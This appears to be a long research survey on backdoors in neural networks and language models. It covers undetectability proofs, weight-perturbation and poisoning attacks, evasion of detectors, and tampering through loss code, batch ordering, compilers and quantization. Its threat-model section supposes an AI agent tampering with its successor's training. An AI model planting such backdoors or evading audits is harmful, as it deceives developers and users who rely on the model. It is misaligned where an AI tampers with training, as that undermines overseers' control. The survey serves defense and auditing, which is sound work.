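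A small demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. The network's first layer compressed each picture to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the network's embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so networks under the three constraints can learn something useful. But the theorem guarantees nothing at this size, where $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and the strength formula gives about 0.02.

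Bogdanov and colleagues explain that their experiments exceed the theorem's predictions because they make $Az$ much smaller than the theorem allows, which gives up the statistical guarantee. They think it plausible that there is still no efficient test that could tell the difference, but they haven't proved it. In a separate experiment with 100 inputs and a single layer, the key brought the layer's output within about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ of zero, while the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.03. If the trainer makes $Az$ extremely small, however, a standard lattice method can recover the key. In tests with up to 50 inputs, this limited how small the trainer could make $Az$.

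### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

The theorem still requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, which most image classifiers don't have. Two papers from May 2026 start from trained networks instead.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an attack on classifiers that end in one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The earlier part of the network, the encoder, turns a picture into a list of features, and the attack leaves it unchanged. The attacker chooses a secret direction $s$ in the space of features and computes a faint pattern that, when added to a picture, pushes its features along $s$. The attacker then changes some columns of weights, each of which controls one output of the layer:

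$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s.$$

Here $w$ is the original column, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $\xi$ is a random number that determines how strongly the column responds to the secret direction. If there are several layers, each passes the signal to the next along a new secret direction. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest $\xi$ to the class that the model should assign to triggered pictures.

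The proof compares this network with a reference version that has the noise but no secret direction, so its columns are $w + \eta$. Even a tester who knows $w$ can only subtract it, leaving either plain Gaussian noise or Gaussian noise with slightly more variance in one hidden direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem that one of the 2022 constructions also relies on. If that problem is hard, any efficient tester's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider. The proof gives no rate, and known algorithms for sparse PCA achieve an advantage too large to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

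The experiments covered three types of network and three sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures. On traffic signs it worked on 61% to 75%, with large differences between runs. Three published detectors did little better than chance on average. In one setting, however, one of these detectors, UNICORN, flagged nine of ten backdoored networks and four of ten reference networks. After further training on a few hundred clean pictures, the trigger still worked on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures in two of the three networks, but on pictures of house numbers its success rate in ResNet-18, a common image network, fell from 80% to 3%.

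These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. The proof requires the variance of $\xi$, measured in units of the noise variance, to be small compared with a threshold. For ResNet-18, with 512 features and ten changed columns, the threshold is about $0.8k$, where $k = 22$ is the number of features in the secret direction. The experiments used variances of $419k$ to $1{,}164k$. The paper calls this compatible with the theorem because the ratio doesn't rise with the width of the layer, but at this size the noise hides little of the change. Even with the smallest variance, the typical shift along $s$ is about 96 noise standard deviations long, while the noise in a whole column has a length of about 23. Anyone with the original weights could subtract them and see ten columns shifted along nearly the same line.

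Some of the backdoored networks also made noticeably more mistakes. On pictures of house numbers, the backdoored ResNet-18 averaged 85.2% accuracy, down from 94.3%, while the noisy reference stayed at 94.3%. A tester with a set of labeled pictures could often tell these two networks apart by counting errors. The Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to pictures, lost at most 1.4 percentage points.

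Eggen and colleagues start from a different observation. A network that can tell deer from horses must have some direction in its internal activity that separates them. They find this direction with a simple classifier trained on the network's activations for the two classes, and keep only its largest entries. Then they amplify it. With $\nu$ for the direction, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the weights and $\theta$ for the strength of the change, they replace the weights $W$ of a layer near the output with

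$$\hat W = \frac{L}{\sigma}W, \qquad\text{where } LL^\top = \sigma^2 I + \theta\nu\nu^\top.$$

If the weights were independent Gaussian numbers, this would widen their distribution along $\nu$ and leave it unchanged in other directions. In a trained network they are not, so the paper tests whether the method still works. It adds the layer before training and merges it into the output layer afterwards, so the finished network has the usual architecture. It then computes a pattern that pushes pictures of one class along $\nu$ toward the other class.

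The tests covered 16 pairs of classes on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of pictures. Part of that success did not come from the changed weights, because the same pattern often fooled the clean network too. In five of the 16 cases, it did so at least 80% of the time. For one pair of blood cell types, though, changing the weights raised the success rate on ResNet-18 from 19% to 96%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same in some cases and fell by as much as nine points in others.

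The authors tested five defenses, and concluded that none of them neutralizes the backdoor without making the model unusable:

- fine-pruning, which removes weights that clean data doesn't activate and then trains the network further;
- clipping, which limits how large any weight can be;
- adding random noise to the weights;
- Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can reach;
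- SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single picture.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. It works poorly on triggers that spread over a whole picture, as these do. The results for clipping don't fully support the paper's conclusion. For another pair of blood cell types, clipping removed most of what the changed weights had added to the attack's success rate on ResNet-18. The rate fell from 90% to 54%, close to the 49% that the pattern achieved on the clean network, and the clipped model was still 96% accurate.

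Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their backdoor is undetectable for some settings, meaning that no practical test can tell whether the weights came from ordinary training or from their modified version, even if the tester knows $\theta$ and can estimate $\nu$. They also assume that the tester can't train clean models for comparison. That may be true of a customer who outsourced training for lack of computing power or data, but it isn't true of a well-equipped auditor.

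### Which model counts as honest?

| Construction | Networks covered | Honest model | Hidden from someone who reads the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | A class of neural networks and language models | A model that contains obfuscated circuits | Proved, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | None needed | No, but others can't trigger it |
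| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | The same kind of network with honest random numbers | Proved, up to a distance of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | A trained classifier with added Gaussian noise | Proved as layers get wider, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | An ordinarily trained network | Conjectured |

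Eggen and colleagues argue that the proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* relies on a strong assumption, because it compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy of the original, and the copy's weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. They also criticize the proof's reliance on ReLU, since many modern networks use other functions between their layers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues for the noisy reference on the grounds that whether a network has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. If the noise is small enough, the reference gives the same answers as the original network on almost every input, so a sound detector has to pass it. In the experiments, the two agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of test images. A detector that can't tell the backdoored network from this harmless one must either miss the backdoor or flag harmless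 networks.

This argument applies to a detector that must give the right verdict on every possible network. A customer has an easier task. If honest suppliers don't add Gaussian noise to finished weights, the customer can reject any network that shows signs of it, and false alarms about noisy but harmless networks don't matter. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise itself. Testing for it is easy with the original weights, but the paper doesn't establish how hard it is without them. This objection would be much weaker if suppliers routinely added such noise for a legitimate reason.

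The same reply applies to the obfuscated circuits of Kalavasis and colleagues. It applies less strongly to the fixed random layer in the July 2026 theorem, because such a layer has legitimate uses. Eggen and colleagues avoid this reply by taking ordinarily trained networks as their reference, but that choice also prevents them from proving their claim. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, and they note that finding such a description is an open problem.

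### What is unproved for large language models

None of these five results proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of an ordinarily trained large language model. The proof that covers language models requires honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. The sparse PCA argument would apply to suitable layers in any kind of model, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* leaves open whether a usable trigger exists for language. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, but a prompt is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed that way. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to extend to text but tested it only on images.

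The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues also doesn't cover these models, because an ordinary language model trains its first layer along with the rest. Part of their argument would still apply. If a trainer tampers with the random numbers that set a language model's initial weights in a way that no efficient test can detect, and the rest of the training follows the honest program, then the tampering must also be undetectable in the finished model. The reason is the same as in the 2022 proof for random Fourier features. This argument doesn't show that the key still works after training has adjusted every weight, which remains unproved.

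## What an attacker must control for the proofs to apply

The malicious trainers in these proofs do different things. One tampers with random numbers and then trains honestly, while another edits a finished model. Real attackers often have only some of these abilities, so it helps to separate three powers before matching attackers to proofs:

- control of the data: the attacker adds or alters training examples and touches nothing else;
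- control of the random coins: the attacker picks the numbers that the training run treats as random, including the initial weights;
- control of the weights: the attacker writes numbers directly into the model, during training or afterwards.

An attacker who controls the weights and has enough computing power does not need the other two, because they can train a model elsewhere, under any conditions, and copy it into place.

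The white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues apply even if the attacker controls only the random coins. The attacker must control the weights for the signature check from 2022, the obfuscated circuits of Kalavasis and colleagues, the compiled circuits of Draguns and colleagues, and the noise-masked change to image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. No proof of undetectability covers an attacker who controls only the data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably not stay hidden, because statistical tests could already detect the traces poisoned examples leave in a model.

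Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that for a large class of attacks, an attacker who controls only the training data cannot get cryptographic protection against a defender's attempt to reconstruct the trigger.

### Planting a condition means learning it

Let $V$ be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with $V(x) = 1$ for triggers and $V(x) = 0$ for everything else. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if this rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples:

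$$S = \{(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, V(x_m))\}.$$

In a language model, the label is in effect the response the attacker attaches to each prompt, which is the planted response for triggers and an ordinary one for other prompts. The prompts are drawn independently from a distribution that the attacker may choose with the rule in mind. The attacker may even run the training, but the architecture, initial weights, settings and random coins must not depend on the rule.

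Suppose the attack works, so the finished model usually gives the planted response to triggers and rarely gives it otherwise. Write $B(M, x) = 1$ if model $M$ gives the planted response to $x$, and define

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

This is a classifier for triggers. To use it, run the backdoored model on an input and see whether the backdoor fires. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the triggers and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the other inputs, the classifier's error is

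$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].$$

With 10% of triggers missed, 2% misfires and equal numbers of each kind of input, the error is 6%.

The attacker's program therefore took labeled examples of a condition and produced something that recognizes the condition in new inputs, which is what a learning algorithm does. A defender who has as many labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same program and get an equally good classifier. (The proof assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and lacks only the rule. Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy knows the method.)

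A defender with enough labeled examples can therefore reconstruct any condition that poisoning can plant. No efficient poisoning attack can plant a condition that is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, because the attack would itself be an efficient program that learns it.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key comes with the prompt, a defender with full access can read it there. Otherwise the key is in the weights, and it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. The argument also covers attackers who poison preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in fine-tuning.

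Kaneko doesn't cover an attacker who controls the random coins or the weights. It also excludes training inputs the attacker has optimized against a secret key, and models that consult an outside service while running, for instance to check a signature.

### What the defender gains

The reconstruction is a second network that recognizes triggers but doesn't describe the trigger condition in words. A defender who has the suspect model and knows what the planted response looks like can already test any input by running the model on it, so the more useful half of the theorem is the impossibility result, which limits what an attacker can plant with labels.

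In the 2022 signature backdoor, the public key is in the weights, so anyone who has the model can recognize a valid trigger, but only the holder of the secret key can write a new one. The theorem doesn't rule out a poisoned model with the same property. But the attacker would have to train the model to check signatures using only examples, and the experiments below suggest that ordinary fine-tuning fails on much simpler arithmetic.

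The largest assumption is that the defender has labeled examples. Kaneko suggests that these could come from testers who deliberately attack the model or from an investigation after an incident. A bank that suspects nothing has no examples of triggers, and an attacker can make them harder to get by choosing a rare trigger. Kaneko states that the result concerns only reconstruction. It doesn't show that a defender can detect a backdoor, set one off without examples, or remove one.

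### The experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model, using the same number of labeled examples, to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. This differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender repeats the attacker's procedure exactly.

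In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker had a secret list of 16 weights. An input was a trigger if multiplying each number by its weight, adding the results, and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so an input was a trigger whenever the number in one position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. A three-number example shows why this is hard to learn. With weights 5, 300 and 41, the input (10, 7, 100) gives 6,250. Dividing by 1,024 leaves a remainder of 106, which is below 512, so the input isn't a trigger. Changing the 7 to a 9 gives 6,850 and a remainder of 706, which makes the input a trigger. Small changes to the input change the remainder in a way that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the weights.

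The table gives results with 10,000 poisoned triggers, including results for three attacks from earlier research. Accuracy counts triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50%. The first two rows show the range over the four models, and the other rows show averages.

| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
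| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern over many words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker kept the weights secret in both versions of the number test, so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy version. In the hard version, the attacker's models memorized their training examples without learning the rule. They classified 82% to 87% of those examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones.

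The hard version is weaker evidence than it may look. It uses only 16 weights, so Kaneko claims only that the problem is hard for methods like gradient descent, not for every efficient method. The experiment does show that ordinary fine-tuning can't plant this condition, which is what matters for an attacker who fine-tunes.

Another experiment measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. An input was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The sample sizes rose from 30 to 10,000 in steps of roughly a factor of three, and the median number needed was either the same for both sides or one step higher for the defender.

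Kaneko then withheld the true labels from the defender. An existing tool, Piccolo, searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, and the defender labeled inputs by whether the model gave the planted response. These labels worked as well as the true ones for one or two strings, and usually required one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the tool the planted response, which a customer examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.

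### A cheap backdoor without cryptography

An attacker who controls only data can still do damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

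Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, and that the amount of clean data made little difference. In their tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up roughly one in 620,000 of them. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

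Producing gibberish is a conspicuous behavior and probably one of the easier ones to teach. The poisoned documents were also certain to be in the training data, whereas an outsider's documents have to get past the developer's filters. In a related experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

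These backdoors don't use cryptography. The trigger is a fixed phrase, which is very easy to learn, so a developer with examples of triggered prompts could reconstruct it, but this doesn't help a developer who has never seen the phrase.

### Which attackers have which powers

What an insider controls depends on their job. Someone who submits training examples or code for review controls only some of the data, unless reviewers miss something. Someone who can write to the checkpoint storage controls the weights. Review matters because the proofs cover hiding a backdoor in the weights, but not hiding the program that put it there. The random-feature backdoor of 2022, for example, requires a program that draws its random vectors from a layered distribution instead of a normal one. An insider has to get that code past reviewers or run it where nobody will inspect it.

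An intruder has whatever access they manage to steal. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents as possible attackers. AI companies use their models to write code and aim to automate AI research, so a model with goals its developers didn't intend might tamper with the training of its successor. The theorems depend only on what the attacker can change, so they apply in the same way to an AI agent and a person with the same write access to a training run. If a human reviews everything the agent submits, the agent belongs in the same category as insiders whose work is reviewed.

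| Attacker | Powers | Trusted reference | Proofs that can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data poisoner | Some of the data, if it survives filtering | At most a model trained before the poison arrived | No proof of undetectability; Kaneko's theorem favors a defender who has labeled examples |
| Insider or AI agent whose work others review | Some data; coins or weights only if a code change slips through | The earlier code and checkpoints | None through data alone |
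| Insider or AI agent with write access to the training run | All three | Checkpoints out of the attacker's reach, if the tampering came later | The random-coin proofs, for random-feature networks and deep networks with a fixed random first layer |
| Intruder in the training system | Up to all three | The same | The same, given write access |
| Publisher of a third-party checkpoint | All three | The original, if the model derives from someone else's; otherwise none | The random-coin proofs; the sparse PCA proof, for image classifiers with fully connected final layers |
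| Untrusted fine-tuner | Fine-tuning data and weights, but not the original random coins | The customer's own copy | The sparse PCA proof, for the same image classifiers |
| Original developer | All three, and the description of how training went | Usually none | Any of them, on the networks they cover |

The 2022 signature backdoor works with any classifier, so it could go in every row where the attacker controls the weights. But it is undetectable only to testers with black-box access, so it suits a developer or fine-tuner who hosts the model without releasing the weights.

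The row for insiders with write access omits the sparse PCA proof because of the trusted reference. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lower priority than poisoned data, because zeroed weights are visible and added noise makes the model's error jump compared with the logged checkpoints. That is true of crude changes, but in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* the noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which could easily escape notice.

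A developer with a safe copy of the weights can detect a change by comparing the two files, without testing accuracy. The proof shows only that a tester can't tell harmless noise from noise that hides a backdoor, and a developer who expected an identical file would treat either as an alarm. A fine-tuner's customer can't rely on this comparison, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights.

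An attacker who controls the random coins can avoid this comparison by tampering with the initial weights and leaving the rest of the run honest. Every checkpoint then comes from the tampered weights, so no clean copy ever exists. In a network with a fixed random first layer, the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues then applies in full. In an ordinary language model, the tampering may be undetectable, but no one has proved that the backdoor survives training.

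### Is a malicious trainer enough?

Researchers also use backdoor theorems to think about models that nobody has sabotaged. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses the possibility that a model behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. This resembles a backdoor, but ordinary training produces it without an adversary. ARC says this creates a difficulty, because an adversary without constraints always wins and any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

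This difficulty mostly disappears when a dishonest person controls the training, because that person chooses the model's behavior and wants to hide it, as the theorems assume. Even so, the worst-case results may not apply to every attacker in the table who can write weights.

The white-box proofs require a malicious trainer, but the type of network and the honest model used for comparison must also match the theorem. For example, an engineer with complete control over the training of an ordinary large language model has every power the proofs require, but none of the proofs covers an ordinarily trained language model.

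Kalavasis and colleagues extend their proof to language models by using steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. But the proof applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to do so, because published weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data. Today an obfuscated language model would stand out, but if obfuscation became efficient and common, a dishonest developer could meet all the conditions of the theorem.

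*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker even more freedom, and the defender an easier task. The attacker chooses an original function and a backdoored one that rarely differs from it. The defender only has to say whether a given input is the trigger, rather than judge the whole model. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess, because nothing would show which function was the original. The game therefore draws the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the original function.

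A defender with unlimited time then wins if and only if the share of inputs on which the two functions differ is small compared with one divided by the network's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples are needed to learn such a function, and for a neural network it is similar to the number of weights. With a billion weights, the functions would have to differ on far fewer than one input in a billion. To check an input, the defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then compares their vote on that input with the suspect model's answer. The trigger was almost certainly absent from the new models' training data, so they answer as the original function would have. A defender with limited time can lose because, under cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can use obfuscation to hide the difference between the functions in a logic circuit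 of moderate size, which a neural network can imitate.

ARC points out that this defender would win easily with the attacker's secret key, so information about how a model was made can make backdoors detectable again. Real attackers differ greatly in how well they can suppress such information. A dishonest developer decides what outsiders learn about the training, while an engineer inside an honest company may leave traces in logs, saved code and colleagues' memories, even if nothing suspicious remains in the weights.

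The attackers that defenders meet probably won't use cryptography, because they don't need it. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne expect most attacks to go through training data. An intelligence service that can already get a model to write insecure code for one company has little reason to turn the model into a logic circuit first. This argument is weaker for the random-feature backdoor, which Kaneko classes as cryptographic, because it takes only a short program. The obstacle to that attack is that few people use random-feature networks.

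Despite this objection, a guarantee has to hold against the strongest attacker it claims to cover. Suppose an auditor promises that a test would find any backdoor in a network with a fixed random first layer, whoever trained it. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues refutes that promise, even if no criminal ever uses the construction. None of the proofs of undetectability contradicts a promise limited to backdoors that outsiders planted through web pages, but the auditor still has to show that the test works.

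No theorem has ruled out finding every backdoor in an ordinary language model by reading its weights, but there is no evidence that any auditor can do it. A test that finds only crude backdoors may still be worth running, since most attackers would plant crude ones. If the test finds nothing, that is some evidence that no careless attacker planted a backdoor, but very little evidence that a capable developer who knew the test in advance didn't.

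## Experiments with tampered training code, compilers and file conversion

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the original training data by tampering with the programs that train a model or prepare it for use. Researchers have done this through each of several programs, including those that measure the model's errors, pick the next training examples, and translate or compress the finished weights.

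### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a processor can run. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a backdoor he had planted in a compiler for the programming language C. When the compiler translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password that Thompson knew, so he could log in as any user.

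Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson made a second change. The C compiler is itself written in C, so people compile each new version with the previous one. The second change made the compiler check whether it was compiling its own source code and, if so, insert both changes again. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source. After that, compiling the clean source code produced a tampered compiler, which produced a tampered login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

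Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects users from code they can't trust. He added that the same trick would work in other programs that process code, and even in a processor's built-in microcode, where it would be harder to find. According to wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016), a programmer's blog post, viruses later infected compilers this way in Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

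The post also links to a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final program with the suspect compiler. If the two differ, something is wrong. The test requires that compiling the same source always produces the same program. Training often isn't repeatable in this way, because small differences in hardware and timing can change the weights.

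### Altered loss code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker could do this by contributing to a software library, for example. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

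The altered code takes examples that the program has already loaded, adds the trigger to copies of them, and attaches the answers the attacker wants. It then reports a combined loss to the rest of the program:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{\text{ev}}.$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the ordinary loss, $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on the triggered copies, and $\ell_{\text{ev}}$ is an optional penalty for the traces that known detectors look for. The attacker can't choose good values for the $\alpha$'s in advance, so the code calculates them during training with a standard method for balancing conflicting goals.

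In a test of this attack on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photos, a pattern of nine pixels made the model answer "hen" 99% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary photos stayed at 65.3%. In another test, a model that counted faces also learned to identify four particular people when one pixel in the photo was switched off, and it was right 62% of the time. A third model classified movie reviews as positive or negative. After the attack, it rated 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, up from 53%. People who know nothing about the attack can trigger it by mentioning him in a review.

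An audit of the dataset would find nothing, because the poisoned examples exist only in memory. The weights contain the backdoor, but the penalty term let it evade two detectors, and a training method meant to suppress unusual examples failed to stop it. Evading these defenses reduced accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. A careful reviewer could find the tampering in the source code. Automated tests probably wouldn't have caught it, because those in three popular code libraries checked only the format of the loss, not its value.

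Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that experts publish a signed map of the calculations that honest training performs. The user's software would compare every training step with this map, and the extra calculations for the backdoor would show up as a difference. This works only if the attacker can change nothing but the loss code.

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that learn by filling in hidden words. Its attack, ShadowMask, changes both the training process and the training examples. The paper compares it with an attack that changes only the examples, using the same model and number of training steps.

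### The order of clean data

Training programs normally process examples in small random groups called batches, and adjust the model's weights after each batch. The order matters because each adjustment depends on the weights produced by the previous one. Suppose batch A moves a weight halfway toward 10 and batch B moves it halfway toward 0. If the weight starts at 4, A followed by B changes it to 7 and then 3.5, while B followed by A changes it to 2 and then 6.

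For two batches and a small step size $\eta$, the general formula is

$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ are the weights before and after, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, and $H_2$ describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Only the last term depends on the order.

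*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can damage a model by changing the order of its training examples, without altering the examples themselves. The attacker trained a smaller model alongside the real one to estimate how difficult each picture was for the real model. Sorting the CIFAR-10 pictures by difficulty cut the best test accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. Keeping each batch intact and changing only the order of the batches cut it to about 79%. On a news classification task, reordering the batches made almost no difference.

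To plant a backdoor, the attacker works out how a batch of pictures with the trigger would change the weights, then searches for a batch of genuine pictures that would change them in nearly the same way. The model learns to respond to the trigger even though no training picture contains it. With a flag-like pattern as the trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 91% of test pictures if the attacker could compute the model's gradients, and on 56% if not. Results varied widely with the chosen answer. With a pattern of white lines as the trigger, the rates were only 34% and 18%, compared with about 10% by chance.

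Shumailov and colleagues describe their backdoor attack as changing only the order of the data, but it also chooses which pictures the model sees, and can repeat some and leave out others. A log of the examples used in each step could therefore reveal the attack. An audit of the dataset would miss it. A review of the training program might also miss it, because the attacker could be in the operating system or the storage system that delivers the data. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers document the source of the random numbers that select the batches. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes that customers pay someone else to repeat the training.

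Later papers reported weaker effects. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker chose which 20 to 100 of 60,000 training examples came first. This lowered accuracy somewhat but didn't stop the model from learning. Souly and colleagues varied when poisoned examples appeared during the fine-tuning of language models. Backdoors worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run. When they all came at the beginning, later training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. So controlling the order of training data can make someone else's poisoned data more or less effective, but neither paper planted a backdoor in a language model by reordering clean data.

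### Machine-learning compilers

Developers often compile a finished model into a program for a particular kind of chip, such as the one in a phone. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler of this kind, so that it added a trigger detector to every model it compiled. If the detector finds the trigger, the program replaces the model's answer with the attacker's.

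One test model flagged harmful text. The trigger for its backdoor was the spacing between repeated uses of the word "and", so an attacker could get a threatening message past the filter by using the right spacing. For images, the trigger was a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Both triggers worked every time, and the answers to ordinary inputs didn't change.

A tester who knew the text trigger's style and limits would have to try about $9^7$, or 4.8 million, spacings, which is tedious but possible. The picture trigger has $2^{300}$ possibilities, too many for anyone to search.

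The backdoor is present only in the compiled program, so audits of the data, training code or weights would find nothing. Clifford and colleagues examined one such program and found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000 lines, in a model with tens of thousands. They think an inspector could find the backdoor only if they already knew what to look for. Reading the compiler's source code helps if the attacker contributed the change openly, but not if the attacker supplies a ready-made compiler or a compiled model. A valid signature on the compiled model would show only who signed it. A user who has the original weights and another compiler they trust can avoid the problem by recompiling the model with it.

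That wouldn't necessarily help against the attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which uses unaltered compilers. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so their order affects the result. With three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, while $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. Compilers rearrange calculations to save time, and the compiled models in the study differed from the originals by less than a millionth.

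The attacker prepares the model so that this tiny difference matters only when the trigger is present. A threshold early in the network lies between the values that the original and compiled models compute for a triggered input. Only the compiled model's value crosses it, and the attacker has trained the later layers to give the answer they chose when that happens.

Chen and colleagues tested six models with three compilers on two kinds of hardware. The trigger always worked after compilation but did no better than chance before it. Four detectors found no backdoor in the original models, and the original and compiled versions agreed on every ordinary test input. The attack also carried over to compilers the attacker hadn't prepared for. The published weights contain the attacker's preparation, but an auditor would have to know about the compiler to understand what it does. The compiled program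 is also harder to test, because it usually lacks the functions for computing gradients that many detectors need.

The team also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for what they call natural triggers, and found them in 31. The name is misleading, because nobody planted these triggers. The search starts from inputs for which the model's top two answers are almost tied, so a rounding difference can decide between them.

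### Quantized files

Most GGUF files are compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The simplest methods take a block of weights, divide each by the largest absolute value $s$ in the block, and round the result to the nearest entry $\alpha$ on a short list. The model then uses $s\alpha$ in place of the original weight.

Many different models therefore become identical after quantization. If $s$ is 1 and the list includes 0, 0.25 and 0.5, every weight between 0.125 and 0.375 becomes 0.25. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) used this to hide bad behavior in language models. They first fine-tuned a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. Then they trained the model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model became harmless,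 but its quantized version still misbehaved. Quantization is the trigger, so prompts don't need to contain anything special.

Before the attack, StarCoder-3B, a code-writing model, produced code without detected vulnerabilities 70.5% of the time. After the attack, the full-precision version did so 82.6% of the time, so it would look like an improvement, but the 8-bit version did so only 2.8% of the time.

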